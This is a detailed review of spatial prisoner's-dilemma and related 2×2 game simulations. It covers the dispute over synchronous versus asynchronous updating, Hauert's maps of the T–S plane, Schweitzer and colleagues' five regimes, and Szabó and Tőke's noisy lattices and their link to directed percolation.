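In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that Nowak and May's players all update their strategies at the same time, whereas people and animals rarely act in unison. One pair may be starting a game while another is finishing, and each player acts on information that may be late or wrong. Atoms in a magnet don't change in unison either, and physicists already knew that simulations of magnets could go wrong if every atom changed at once.

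The objection is also mathematical. A synchronous lattice changes in discrete steps, like a difference equation, which can behave chaotically if it is sufficiently nonlinear. A system that changes continuously obeys a differential equation, whose solutions may look quite different. The chaos and the carpets might therefore result from synchronous updating.

### One defector on 99 × 99 sites

To test this, Huberman and Glance took one of Nowak and May's examples, a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators with fixed edges and a single defector in the centre. With the original rules, including self-interaction and synchronous updating, they reproduced the symmetrical carpet and showed it at generation 217.

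They then divided time into steps so short that at most one player revised in each. Scores changed continuously as neighbours changed, and each player revised as often on average as before. Every player was a defector within about a hundred generations. Since the edge lies 49 sites from the centre, defection must have spread at about half a site per generation or faster. They reported the same result whenever the lattice started with at least one defector, and concluded that Nowak and May's results were weak evidence that territory favours cooperation. They also doubted the universal cooperator frequency of 0.318.

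Huberman and Glance gave no value of b, but Nowak and May drew their carpet-like pattern for b between 1.8 and 2. In that range, counting neighbours shows the effect of update timing. With synchronous updating, a whole row of defectors along a straight border switches to cooperation at once, because each defector earns 3b, which is less than the 6 earned by the cooperators next to it.

In the earlier border example, under asynchronous updating, a single defector switches to cooperation first, which gives the defector beside it a fourth cooperating neighbour. That defector now scores 4b, between 7.2 and 8, while the best cooperator it touches scores 7, so it remains a defector. The new cooperator also touches this defector, so it switches back if it revises before that defector does. Long fronts of cooperators stall this way once 4b exceeds 7, or b > 7/4, whereas under synchronous updating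 they advance up to b = 2.

Defectors can spread from the corners of a block without coordination. A defector at a corner scores 5b, more than the 9 of an interior cooperator, and converts a neighbour. The new defector has five to seven cooperating neighbours, so it also scores more than 9. Cooperators still need coordination to erode the sides of the block, so the balance that kept both strategies in Nowak and May's runs disappears.

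Huberman and Glance also considered a possible defence of synchronous models, that information takes time to travel. If a score stands for the number of a player's offspring, it should depend on past games as well as present ones. When they let players revise one at a time using old scores, some cooperation returned. Longer delays left more cooperators in the end, and with delays of several generations the lattice also took longer to settle. This fits the neighbour count, because the old scores a defector compares don't yet include its neighbour's gain from the last conversion. Huberman and Glance didn't think this rescued the original model, since delayed systems have complicated behaviour that doesn't reduce to the synchronous case.

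### The reply

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in the same journal with *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation* (1994). They dropped the assumptions of the 1992 model, instead scattering players at random in two or three dimensions, giving low scorers some chance of winning a site, and letting players update in continuous time. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted. Their longer paper, *More Spatial Games* (1994), covered the same changes in more detail.

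May called Huberman and Glance's view on the timing of updates "extreme". He agreed that interactions sometimes occur in continuous time, but said that this is far from always true in biology. Plants or insects that all reproduce in one season and then die come close to updating simultaneously.

The simulations with asynchronous updating covered b from 1 to 2. Nowak and Sigmund, who later summarised them, agreed that under best-takes-over, coexistence at large b occurs only with synchronous updating. They added that this applies to a rather limited part of the range, and that elsewhere cooperators persist under both kinds of updating. They gave no exact threshold, but based on the neighbour count it should be close to 7/4 or 9/5 when players also play against themselves.

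When b = 1.2, a single defector doesn't take over the lattice. It scores 9.6, more than an interior cooperator's 9, so the first neighbour to revise becomes a defector. Both defectors now have seven cooperating neighbours and score 8.4. They can't convert anyone else, because every cooperator beside them also touches one that scores 9. Neither becomes a cooperator, because the best cooperators they touch score 8. The lattice stops changing, with two defectors among 9,801 players. With synchronous updating, the lone defector would instead repeatedly grow into a 3 × 3 block and shrink back. Almost everyone cooperates in both cases, so Huberman and Glance's claim about any start with a defector can't hold for the whole line.

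Nowak's textbook illustrates the reverse invasion. Without self-interaction and with b = 1.59, a 3 × 3 cluster of cooperators spreads through a field of defectors even though players update one at a time. A long front would stall at this b, because a defector beside one that has already switched touches four cooperators and scores 4b = 6.36, more than the 6 scored by the best cooperator nearby. A short side can still advance, because after the defector opposite its middle switches, the next one touches only three cooperators and scores 4.77, so it switches too. The value 1.59 is also just below 8/5, where defectors begin to spread from corners.

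In the tests with irregular positions, two players are neighbours if they are closer than some distance r, so some players have more neighbours than others. Cooperators survived up to certain values of r, and how many survived depended on the starting pattern. In Nowak's account of these runs, all players revise together and copy the best neighbour, so the runs address whether cooperation needs a regular square grid, not whether it needs simultaneous updating.

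### Probabilistic winning

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replaced best-takes-over with a rule in which the score only affects the odds. The probability that site j holds a cooperator in the next generation is

P_j = Σ A_i^m s_i / Σ A_i^m

Here A_i is the score of the player at site i, and s_i is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. Both sums run over site j and its neighbours. The exponent m sets how much the scores matter.

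- At m = 0 every score becomes 1, so each player in the neighbourhood has the same chance of taking the site. This is random drift, in which the game has no influence.
- At m = 1 the chance is proportional to the score.
- As m goes to infinity, the highest score outweighs all the others and the rule becomes best-takes-over.

With b = 1.9 and self-interaction, a defector on a straight border faces three cooperators that score 6 each. The defector and the two defectors beside it score 5.7 each, and the three defectors behind it score 0. A cooperator takes the site with probability one third at m = 0, 51 per cent at m = 1 and 63 per cent at m = 10, and the probability approaches 1 as m goes to infinity.

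The cooperator on the other side of the border stays a cooperator under best-takes-over, because it touches interior cooperators who score 9. At m = 1 it has a 28 per cent chance of becoming a defector. The interior cooperators, who have the highest scores, compete only for sites that cooperators already hold. Nowak and Sigmund said that a patch of cooperators can't efficiently "export" its advantage when m = 1. David Wilson and colleagues had noticed the same effect in a related model in 1992.

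Cooperation at m = 1 accordingly survived only in a rather small region of b. The effect of update timing was reversed here, though, and cooperators and defectors coexisted for more values of b with asynchronous updating than with synchronous updating. Asynchronous updating therefore harms cooperators only where they depend on rows of players advancing together, and random winning has already broken up those rows.

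Cooperators also did much better when a site could stay empty if all its neighbours scored poorly. Defectors then left empty sites around them, and cooperators moved in. Cooperation persisted even at m = 1 and with a very large temptation.

Strictly speaking, every mixture of strategies under probabilistic winning is temporary, because chance can always eliminate one strategy, and a lost strategy cannot return without mutation. According to Nowak, elimination takes so long in most cases that it matters as little as the end of the synchronous transients above b = 1.8.

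### Three results that break the well-mixed rules

*More Spatial Games* also reported three results about average payoffs that contradict what one would expect from the replicator equation. Average payoffs determine the outcome in a well-mixed population. On a lattice, a player compares itself only with its neighbours, so the outcome depends on the scores near the border between the two strategies. The paper calls these scores "local relative payoffs".

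Strategies can coexist with unequal average payoffs. In a well-mixed population a mixture lasts only if both types earn the same, and this condition determines x*. On a lattice under best-takes-over, without self-interaction and with b = 1.7, a 3 × 3 block of cooperators among defectors neither grows nor shrinks. Its centre scores 8, the middle site of each side 5 and each corner 3, for an average of 4.4, while nearly all the defectors score 0. The block does not grow because the defectors touching the middle of a side score 5.1, and the best cooperator next to them scores 5.

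The strategy with the higher average payoff can die out. Suppose b = 2.7 and the lattice has wrapped edges and consists of a band of cooperators 100 columns wide and an equally wide band of defectors. The cooperators average about 7.9 and the defectors about 0.2. But a defector on the border scores 8.1, more than any cooperator, so the border cooperators switch and their band loses a column on each side in every generation. Most defectors score poorly, but they have no cooperators as neighbors, so their scores don't affect whether cooperators switch. Cooperators vanish after 50 generations, although their average payoff is higher until then.

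*A strategy can vanish although it grows when rare.* Ecologists measure growth from rarity by the basic reproductive ratio, the average number of successors of a single individual among strangers. Above 1, a rare type should spread. For a lone cooperator at m = 1, with self-interaction and synchronous updating, the formula for probabilistic winning gives

4/(1 + 5b) + 4/(1 + 3b) + 1/(1 + 8b).

The terms are for the four orthogonal neighbours, the four diagonal ones and the cooperator's own site. The sum is 1.78 at b = 1 and 1.27 at b = 1.5, and doesn't fall below 1 until just before b = 2. By this measure cooperators should be able to invade over almost the whole range, but in the simulations they survived in only a small part of it. Nowak and Sigmund explain that the ratio covers only the first step. If larger clusters can't grow much, the cooperators remain in small groups, and chance can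 eliminate them all.

The last of these findings makes it hardest to draw a phase diagram by hand. In a well-mixed population, the sign of S alone determines whether rare cooperators increase, which fixes a phase boundary at S = 0. On a lattice, one must also know what happens to groups of cooperators of different sizes.

### Lindgren and Nordahl leave the line

All of these studies held S at or next to 0. In *Evolutionary dynamics of spatial games*, Lindgren and Nordahl (1994) set R = 1 and S = 0, and varied T from 1 to 2 and P from 0 to 1. After rescaling to P = 0, these values cover the part of the prisoner's dilemma region where T + S < 2. They mainly studied repeated games between players with memory, but began with players who always cooperate or always defect, on a lattice with von Neumann neighbourhoods.

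According to Nowak and Sigmund, the resulting diagram has five areas. In one, everyone defects. In the others, cooperators survive in small domains, in rigid lines, in shifting chaos, or as a background crossed by a connected network of defectors. The boundary of total defection is T + P = 2 in Lindgren and Nordahl's units. Subtracting 2P from both sides gives T − P = 2(1 − P), so the boundary in the T–S plane is the vertical line T = 2. The corner count for four neighbours gave the same value, and neither of the scores compared there depends on S.

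Lindgren and Nordahl also tried asynchronous updating and found that it made little difference, apart from removing the spiral waves that some strategies with memory produced. This is evidence that cooperation does not generally collapse without simultaneous updating, though most of their simulations used more complex strategies than Nowak and May's.

### Where each side was right

On the line S = 0, under best-takes-over and with self-interaction, Huberman and Glance were right that cooperators die out without simultaneous updating when b is between roughly 1.8 and 2. Cooperators in this range depend on straight fronts that advance together. The carpets and the constant frequency of 0.318 occurred in the same range.

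Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May were right that at lower values of b, cooperators outlast a single defector and can even invade without updating simultaneously. They were also right that cooperators can survive without a regular lattice or perfectly reliable copying, though at m = 1 their survival requires a small temptation or some empty sites. Neither side had tested how much the timing of updates matters away from S = 0. Roca and colleagues studied this for the whole plane in 2009.

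## Hauert's maps of the whole plane, 2001–2002

The dispute over timing concerned a single line of the plane, and Christoph Hauert, then at the University of Vienna, studied the rest. His 2001 article *Fundamental clusters in spatial 2×2 games* and the maps he published a year later are based on the idea that what happens to a small compact group of players determines what happens to the whole lattice. Hauert shared the credit for this rule of thumb with Killingback, Doebeli and Knowlton, who had applied it in 1999 to a game with variable investments.

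On a lattice with S < 0, a lone cooperator does badly, but a group of cooperators may do better. If some small group grows whenever it is surrounded by defectors, one such group is enough to spread across a lattice of any size, and a large random lattice almost always contains one. We can therefore predict whether cooperators will spread among thousands of players by comparing a few scores.

### The growth lines

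With Moore neighbourhoods, Hauert's fundamental cluster is a 3 × 3 block of cooperators among defectors. The centre scores 8. The middle player of each side has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and scores 5 + 3S. Each corner scores 3 + 5S. The best-placed defector outside stands opposite the middle of a side, touches three cooperators and scores 3T. Under the best-takes-over rule, the defectors along the side switch if 5 + 3S > 3T, or

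T < S + 5/3.

The scores along the flat side of a larger block are the same, so a block that starts to grow can continue. Hauert added the condition S > −5/3, which matters only where T is negative. There, defectors at the border score less than the defectors behind them, who score 0, so the cooperators have to score more than 0. Roca and colleagues later confirmed the line and noted that a 2 × 3 rectangle is large enough to grow, because the two players in the middle of its long sides also have five cooperating neighbours.

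With von Neumann neighbourhoods, the weak point is the corner. In a 2 × 2 block every cooperator is a corner, with two cooperating and two defecting neighbours, and scores 2 + 2S. A defector beside it touches one cooperator and scores T. The block grows at its corners if

T < 2 + 2S,

with S > −1 as the matching condition for negative T. Along a flat side, cooperators score 3 + S, so sides can advance at higher temptations than corners can. Between the two limits, a square block grows outward from the middle of each side, tapers into a diamond and stops.

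Hauert noted that clusters of cooperators with only diagonal boundaries are stable for 1 < T < 2. A defector on such a boundary touches two cooperators and scores 2T, while every boundary cooperator touches an interior cooperator who scores 4, so no cooperator in the cluster switches until T reaches 2.

The Moore line runs from the point T = 1, S = −2/3 to T = 5/3, S = 0, where it meets Nowak and May's edge threshold. The von Neumann line runs from T = 1, S = −1/2 to T = 2, S = 0. Each line cuts a triangle off the prisoner's dilemma region, next to the corner where all four quadrants meet. In the square with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0, the triangle covers 22 per cent of the area for eight neighbours and 25 per cent for four. Defection should win in the rest of the square unless a frozen cluster survives.

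### Nowak and May's conditions away from S = 0

The same counting extends the other thresholds from the line S = 0 to the surrounding plane. The table covers Moore neighbourhoods without self-interaction and S below 1.

| Event | Condition | At S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A lone defector converts its neighbours | 8T > 8 | T > 1 |
| A large defector square grows at the corners | 5T > 8 | T > 8/5 |
| A 3 × 3 block of cooperators survives | 3T < 8 | T < 8/3 |
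| Cooperators advance along a flat edge | 3T < 5 + 3S | T < 5/3 |
| A 2 × 2 block of cooperators grows | 2T < 3 + 5S | T < 3/2 |
| A lone cooperator converts its neighbours | T < 8S | never |

A cooperator's score depends on S only if it touches defectors. In the first three rows, an interior cooperator with a score of 8 sets the boundary, so the boundaries are vertical lines. In the last three rows, a cooperator that touches defectors sets the boundary, so the boundaries slant. The more defectors a cooperator touches, the more its score drops as S falls. A 2 × 2 block cannot grow at any T > 1 if S is below −0.2, while a flat edge can still advance at S = −0.6 if T is close to 1.

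Nowak and May's shifting coexistence needs defectors who spread from corners and cooperators who advance along edges. Hauert's 2002 paper has a growth line only for cooperators, but one can add the defectors' line from the table. Both kinds of cluster grow where

T > 8/5 and T < S + 5/3.

This is a wedge that opens upwards from the point where the two lines cross, at T = 8/5 and S = 8/5 − 5/3 = −1/15. At S = 0 it spans Nowak's range, from T = 8/5 to T = 5/3. The part in the prisoner's dilemma region is a triangle with two sides of length 1/15, which covers about 0.2 per cent of the square described above. The most famous patterns in the subject therefore lie almost entirely in the snowdrift region and on the border.

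With self-interaction, an interior cooperator scores 9 and one on a flat edge scores 6 + 3S. The conditions become T > 9/5 and T < S + 2, so the tip of the wedge moves down to S = −1/5 at T = 9/5. The part of the wedge inside the prisoner's dilemma region is nine times as large as without self-interaction, but it still covers only 2 per cent of the square.

These conditions compare large clusters, so they don't fully determine the outcome in the wedge. Near T = 1.6, lone cooperators convert all their neighbours once S exceeds 0.2, and scattered individuals then matter as much as blocks. With four neighbours, the corresponding condition is 4S > T. *Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) reports that on a four-neighbour lattice the smallest cluster that grows at S = 0 is 2 × 2, while at S = 0.5 single cooperators seed clusters that end up much less compact.

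### The simulations

Hauert's 2002 maps cover T and S from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.2, or 2,601 games. For each game he randomly filled a 51 × 51 lattice with wrapped edges, ran it for 24 generations, and averaged the cooperator frequency over another 24. He repeated this ten times.

Hauert mapped the plane for two initial cooperator frequencies (0.2 and 0.8), von Neumann and Moore neighbourhoods, synchronous and asynchronous updating, and three rules for how players change strategy. The rules were best-takes-over; "imitate the better", which resembles the replicator rule; and proportional updating, which is the probabilistic winning of Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May with m = 1. The combinations gave 24 maps, from about 624,000 runs. Beside each map he printed another showing the difference from the well-mixed prediction.

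Hauert chose the short runs deliberately. A strategy takes at least half as many generations to spread across the lattice as the lattice has columns, so after 24 generations the lattice's finite size could not yet have affected the players, and he expected the frequencies to hold for lattices of any size. Under best-takes-over, this is just long enough for a single seed to affect the result, because a 3 × 3 block that gains a layer on every side in each generation is 51 sites wide after 24.

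Hauert acknowledged that this approach overestimates the share of the rarer strategy and that some games near the boundaries take extremely long to settle, especially under chance-based rules. Roca and colleagues later rejected his results for those rules for this reason.

Hauert's step of 0.2 is also coarse for the region that attracted the most interest. His grid has 500 games with T > 1 and S < 0, but only three lie below the Moore growth line: (T, S) = (1.2, −0.2), (1.2, −0.4) and (1.4, −0.2). For von Neumann neighbourhoods, two lie below the line and two exactly on it. None lies in the prisoner's dilemma part of the wedge. The grid's values of T between 1 and 2 (6/5, 7/5, 8/5 and 9/5) are all among Nowak and May's transition points, so ties between scores affect the result at each of them when S = 0. Hauert's maps are good evidence for the broad layout of the plane but weak evidence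 for the exact position of any boundary inside the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt regions

In most of the lower right quadrant, the lattice made no difference and everyone defected. But in the small area near T = 1 and S = 0, cooperators survived and could even dominate. When a fifth of the players cooperated at the start and everyone used best-takes-over, the edge of this area followed the growth lines.

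When runs started with 80 per cent cooperators, islands of cooperators often formed beyond the growth lines in the first few generations and then stayed forever, which raised the measured frequency of cooperators. These islands were diamonds with von Neumann neighbourhoods and blocks of at least 3 × 3 with Moore neighbourhoods. They disappeared under imitate-the-better, and Hauert remarked that the slightest random disturbance would destroy them. The cooperative area near the corner also shrank as the rules became more random, and with proportional updating cooperators could hardly persist in a prisoner's dilemma.

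The lattice had its strongest effect in the stag hunt region, where the effect depended on the update rule. Under best-takes-over, the growth line replaces the unstable mixture x* as the boundary. In the square with T between 0 and 1 and S between −1 and 0, a well-mixed population that starts with a fifth cooperating reaches full cooperation in 12.5 per cent of the games. On the lattice, 94 per cent of the same square lies on the cooperative side of the growth line for the Moore neighbourhood, and 75 per cent for the von Neumann neighbourhood.

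Such a start contains few large blocks. A 51 × 51 lattice with a fifth of its sites cooperating should contain about four 2 × 2 blocks of cooperators. Roughly one lattice in three should contain a 2 × 3 rectangle, and one in 750 a 3 × 3 block. The clusters that decide the outcome therefore usually have to form from looser groups in the first few generations, and a larger lattice offers more chances for this. Hauert also found that the von Neumann line still had some influence below S = −1, where no isolated 2 × 2 block can grow, and attributed this to less regular arrangements of cooperators.

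With the two random rules, the lattice instead made the outcome depend less on the starting mixture. Compared with a well-mixed population, cooperation won in more games if few players started as cooperators, and in fewer games if many did.

### The snowdrift and harmony regions

Cooperators and defectors coexisted on Hauert's lattices where T > 1 and S > 0, almost regardless of the starting mixture, but cooperators were usually at a lower frequency than the well-mixed value x*. In hawk–dove terms, spatial structure generally favoured hawks, and Hauert expected animals in rigidly structured populations to escalate fights more often than the replicator equation predicts.

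Results were less uniform in the snowdrift region proper. With Moore neighbourhoods, the lattice favoured doves for T between roughly 1 and 2, while for T above 2 hawks were far more frequent than expected. The lattice most clearly favoured doves under best-takes-over with synchronous updating and 80 per cent initial cooperators, the kind of setting in which Killingback and Doebeli had reported more doves in 1996. Hauert warned that the outcome in this square depends sensitively on the initial state and the rule, and later studies of the snowdrift game support this.

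The third condition in the table above may partly explain the excess of hawks at high T. Once T exceeds 8/3, a defector at a flat edge scores more than an interior cooperator, so compact groups of cooperators can't last even when S is positive.

The frequencies in this quadrant also formed discrete levels, which Hauert found "interesting" and did not explain. Under best-takes-over, they have the same cause as Nowak and May's steps on the line S = 0. A cooperator with c cooperating neighbours out of eight scores c + (8 − c)S, and a defector with d of them scores dT. The game changes only where two such scores tie, on one of the straight lines

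c + (8 − c)S = dT.

These lines cut the plane into polygons, and all games within a polygon have identical histories from the same start. With four neighbours there are fewer possible scores, so the polygons are fewer and larger. This fits Hauert's observation that the levels were more pronounced with four neighbours.

Imitate-the-better also produced levels. The same lines determine who can copy whom under that rule, and the size of the difference in score affects only how fast the copying happens. Proportional updating produced an almost smooth surface, as one would expect, because it lets any player copy any neighbour with a positive score.

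In the harmony quadrant, where T < 1 and S > 0, cooperation won with or without a lattice. But Hauert (2003), in the interactive online tutorial *2×2 games*, noted that an isolated cooperator becomes less and less likely to expand when S is small. At T = 0.8 and S = 0.05, for example, a lone cooperator with eight neighbours scores 0.4 and each neighbour scores 0.8, so under best-takes-over the cooperator becomes a defector. With these payoffs, a few cooperators would spread in a well-mixed population, but on the lattice they need to start in a cluster.

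### Why the timing of updates mattered so little

Hauert found surprisingly small differences between synchronous and asynchronous updating. Asynchronous updating smoothed the abrupt changes and slightly lowered the cooperator frequency, but the layout of the maps stayed the same in both neighbourhoods.

This seems to conflict with Huberman and Glance, who lost every cooperator by changing the timing, but counting neighbours reconciles the two results. Without self-interaction, a long straight front can advance one player at a time only if 4T < 6 + 2S, or T < 3/2 + S/2. T must therefore lie between 3/2 + S/2 and S + 5/3 for asynchronous updating to stall a front that would advance under synchronous updating. These two limits meet at T = 4/3 and S = −1/3, and for lower values of S the timing has no effect on whether a front can move.

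In the prisoner's dilemma region, the affected games form a thin triangle with corners at this crossing point and at T = 3/2 and T = 5/3 on the line S = 0. The triangle covers about 3 per cent of the unit square. None of Hauert's grid points falls inside it, although T = 1.4 with S = −0.2 lies on its edge, so his maps could hardly have shown the effect in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Huberman and Glance had found the effect because Nowak and May's most striking example lay in the corresponding range for players who also play against themselves.

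### Axelrod's game on the map

Hauert placed two well-known prisoner's dilemmas on his maps, both at S = −0.5. Axelrod's game lies at T = 2. The game Nowak and Sigmund used in 1994, which has an original temptation of 4 instead of 5, lies at T = 1.5. The Moore growth line is at T = 7/6 for this value of S, so clusters cannot grow in either game. Hauert wrote that both games also lie outside the region where 3 × 3 clusters are stable, so the lattice ends in uniform defection.

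The claim about stability is wrong under the best-takes-over rule. In Axelrod's game, the centre of a 3 × 3 island scores 8, the middle of each side 3.5 and each corner 0.5, while the best defector outside scores 3T = 6. Every member of the island touches the centre, so none copies a defector and the island stays as it is. In the other game, the best defector scores only 4.5. Segovia-Martin's upper limit of T = 8/3 for such islands at S = 0 comes from comparing 8 with 3T, so it is the same at S = −0.5.

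The remark also conflicts with a statement elsewhere in Hauert's paper that 3 × 3 and larger clusters are stable beyond the growth line as long as T < 2, which includes the game with T = 1.5. The limit of 2 is too low for eight neighbours, though it is correct for diamond-shaped clusters with four neighbours.

Whether this changes the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators. If 20 per cent of the players cooperate at the start, a 3 × 3 island is so rare that Hauert's prediction of uniform defection is almost always right. If 80 per cent do, about ten of the 2,601 sites lie at the centre of a 5 × 5 square of cooperators. The inner nine players of such a square have only cooperators as neighbours, so they cannot change in the first generation, whatever the payoffs. By the end of that generation, most of the cooperators around them have switched to defection, leaving a 3 × 3 island.

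An island of cooperators is vulnerable in the first generations, because defectors beside it may also touch stray cooperators. In Axelrod's game, a defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 10 and invades the island. Islands that survive this period last indefinitely under best-takes-over. Under any rule that involves chance, they erode and Hauert's conclusion holds.

### Five regimes for four neighbours

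In the same year, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein drew a phase diagram for von Neumann neighbourhoods and best-takes-over, using the same comparisons of scores at a border that gave their thresholds on the line S = 0, without relying on a grid of simulations. They fixed R = 3 and S = 0 and varied T from 3 to 6 and P from 0 to 3. After rescaling, three of their six boundaries become the vertical lines T = 4/3, T = 2 and T = 4, and the other three become the slanted lines T = (3 + S)/2, T = 2 + 2S and T = 3 + S. The line T = 2 + 2S is Hauert's corner line.

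The last column of this table gives each region's share of the unit square with T between 1 and 2 and S between −1 and 0.

| Region | Position in the T–S plane | Outcome according to Schweitzer and colleagues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | T < 4/3 and T < 2 + 2S | cooperators are the majority, in large domains | 14% |
| B | T > 4/3 and T < (3 + S)/2 | cooperators are a minority, in shifting domains | 3% |
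| C | 4/3 < T < 2, T > (3 + S)/2 and T < 3 + S | cooperators survive in a few small clusters | 64% |
| D | the remaining games with T < 4 | defectors take over from any random start | 19% |
| E | T > 4 | defectors take over from every start | 0% |

The lines that bound A, B and C meet at T = 4/3 and S = −1/3. Region B corresponds to the wedge for eight neighbours, but it extends further into the prisoner's dilemma, to S = −1/3 instead of −1/15.

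Schweitzer and colleagues illustrated regions A, B and C with runs on 40 × 40 sites that started from a single 3 × 3 block of cooperators or from random patterns with 50, 75 or 90 per cent cooperators. At T = 1.2 and S = −0.2, in region A, cooperators became the majority almost regardless of the starting pattern, and narrow strips of defectors separated their domains. This game is one of the three prisoner's dilemmas below Hauert's Moore line, and it is also below his von Neumann line. At T = 1.36 and S = −0.2, in region B, the single block grew, split and regrew, and the cooperator frequency kept swinging widely and averaged below one half.

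At T = 1.75 and S = −0.5, in region C, the block grew from 9 to 13 cooperators and stopped. Counting neighbours gives the same result. A cooperator in the middle of a side scores 3 + S = 2.5, more than the 1.75 of the defector opposite, so the block gains one player on each side. A corner cooperator scores only 1, so the block doesn't grow there. The result is a diamond of 13 players, of the type Hauert had described as stable.

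They also tried a different game at the point they had used for region A. Each player formed a group with its four nearest neighbours, and everyone in the group played everyone else. Since each player belonged to five groups, it played 20 games per generation and met some players two steps away, but it still copied only its four nearest neighbours. From the single block of nine, cooperation reached 95 per cent of the lattice, compared with 52 per cent in the ordinary game. From a random start, cooperators nearly died out in the first three generations before they recovered. The boundaries above therefore hold only if players meet the same neighbours they copy.

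Hauert's corner line and the boundaries of the five regions differ in two places. His line forms the lower boundary of region A and then continues through region C, where Schweitzer and colleagues did not treat it as a boundary. On the side of the line with S closer to 0, corners grow and clusters keep spreading, as in the railway networks that Nowak found on the line S = 0. On the other side, clusters freeze after a few steps, as the diamond of 13 did. The part of region C where clusters keep growing takes up about 8 per cent of the unit square.

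The other disagreement concerns region D. At S = −0.6, the diagram shows small clusters surviving at T = 1.5 but all cooperators dying out at T = 1.2, even though the temptation is lower. Neighbour counts don't explain this difference. In a plus-shaped group of five cooperators, the centre scores 4, while the best defector touching the group scores 2T, which is 3 at T = 1.5 and 2.4 at T = 1.2. All four arms touch the centre, so the group is frozen in both games and in every other game with T between 1 and 2. The claim that cooperators die out from any random start is therefore too strong for this part of region D, which probably belongs with the frozen clusters of region C. Hauert's maps support this, since diamonds raised the cooperator frequency from T = 1 to T = 2 when 80 per cent of the players cooperated at the start.

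The two 2002 studies also disagree about one of the standard games, the one with a temptation of 4. It lies at T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, inside region C, where Schweitzer and colleagues expected a few small clusters to survive and Hauert expected none. The studies agree on Axelrod's game, which lies exactly on the boundary between C and D because, at T = 2, a defector with two cooperating neighbours scores 4, the same as an interior cooperator. Both concluded that a random start there always ends in defection.

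## Noise and gradual extinction in the prisoner's dilemma, 1998–2008

The frozen islands in Hauert's 2002 diagrams last only as long as no player mistakenly copies a neighbour with a lower payoff. From the late 1990s, the Budapest physicist György Szabó and his colleagues studied lattices where players constantly make such mistakes, and their phase boundaries are quite different from Hauert's.

The players revise their strategies one at a time, each comparing its payoff with that of a randomly chosen neighbour under the Fermi rule. At K = 0.1, a player copies a neighbour who earned 0.5 more than itself with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.99. At K = 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵), or 0.62. A player also copies a neighbour who earned 0.5 less than itself in 0.7 per cent of cases at K = 0.1 and in 38 per cent at K = 1.

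The noise can represent fluctuating payoffs, errors of decision or perception, emotions or free will, according to *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (2009). In *Game theory and physics*, Hauert and Szabó (2005) preferred the Fermi rule to the replicator rule partly because the replicator rule excludes mistakes and its copying probability has a kink where two scores are equal. This hardly changes the average frequencies, but it affects the fluctuations that physicists use to classify phase transitions.

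Noise also removes the polygonal regions that the best-takes-over rule produces in the T–S plane, because under the Fermi rule any small change in T or S slightly changes the probability that a player copies a neighbor.

### Three phases on the line S = 0

Szabó and Tőke's *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998) kept Nowak and May's payoffs and their rule that each player also plays against itself, but gave each player four neighbours. The simulations started from random patterns on lattices 200 to 1,000 sites wide. The long-run frequency of cooperators no longer depended on the starting mixture, because chance keeps moving clusters that would freeze under the best-takes-over rule.

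Szabó and Tőke found three phases. At K = 0.5, cooperators take over the whole lattice if T is below 1.2687, the two strategies coexist between 1.2687 and 1.6644, and defectors take over above 1.6644. At K = 0.1, the upper critical value is 1.8472. They gave no lower critical value for K = 0.1 because the frequencies near full cooperation didn't follow the curve used to locate the threshold.

Cooperators can eliminate defectors even though a lone defector scores more than its neighbours. A lone defector among cooperators scores 4T, and each cooperator beside it scores 4 (from three neighbours and itself), so one of them soon becomes a defector. Each of the two defectors now has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3T. If T < 4/3, this is less than the 4 scored by the cooperators beside them, and one of the pair switches back. The remaining defector may be on either site, so its position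 wanders over time. Szabó and Tőke called these wandering groups of defectors "gangs". Two gangs that collide can merge into one, and a gang can vanish when its last defector copies a lower-scoring cooperator. At T = 1.2, a lone defector scores 4.8 against its neighbours' 4, and when it revises its strategy it becomes a cooperator with probability 17 per cent at K = 0.5, but only 0.03 per cent at K = 0.1. Below the lower critical value of T, gangs disappear faster than they split. In Nowak and May's model, small groups of defectors stay in place and therefore last forever.

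Near the upper critical value, by contrast, a few colonies of cooperators drift among a large majority of defectors. The colonies change shape as they move, and they split, merge or die out.

With eight neighbours, and still with self-interaction, both critical values were lower. The upper one was below 1.4 at K = 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, far below the range of 1.8 to 2 where Nowak and May had found their shifting patterns. This didn't surprise Szabó and Tőke, since cooperators in that range need straight fronts. The loss of cooperation between 1.4 and 1.8 has another cause. Under best-takes-over, a cooperator that has just advanced beyond a straight front keeps cooperating up to T = 7/4, because it also compares scores with the cooperators behind it. Under the Fermi rule it compares scores with only one neighbour. If that neighbour is the defector next to it on the front, which scores 4T against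 its own 4, it will probably switch, whatever the cooperators behind it score.

### What it means to die out gradually

In a well-mixed population on the line S = 1 − T, the frequency of cooperators jumps from 1 to 0 as T passes 1. On the noisy lattice it sinks continuously to zero, and near the threshold it follows a power law,

x ∝ (T_c − T)^β,

where T_c is the upper critical value. Szabó and Tőke measured β = 0.56 ± 0.03 at K = 0.1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at K = 0.5. With an exponent of 0.58, halving the distance to the threshold lowers the frequency by a third, and coming ten times closer still leaves about a quarter of it. The curve therefore drops ever more steeply as it nears zero, but it has no jump.

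Physicists know the value 0.58 from directed percolation, a model in which water trickles down through porous rock whose channels are open or blocked at random. If enough channels are open, some water runs down forever; otherwise every trickle ends. If depth represents time, a trickle that branches, joins another or dries up corresponds to a colony of cooperators that splits, merges or vanishes. Epidemics behave in the same way, with infected people in place of wet channels.

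All these systems have an absorbing state, which they can enter but never leave. Dry rock stays dry, and a lattice without cooperators has nobody to copy cooperation from. Grassberger and Janssen conjectured that all models with a single quantity that can die out and a single absorbing state have the same exponents near their thresholds, and so belong to one universality class, unless they have some special symmetry. The noisy prisoner's dilemma has two absorbing states, all cooperators and all defectors, with a separate transition into each. At K = 0.5 both transitions fitted this class, with β = 0.62 ± 0.05 for the extinction of defectors.

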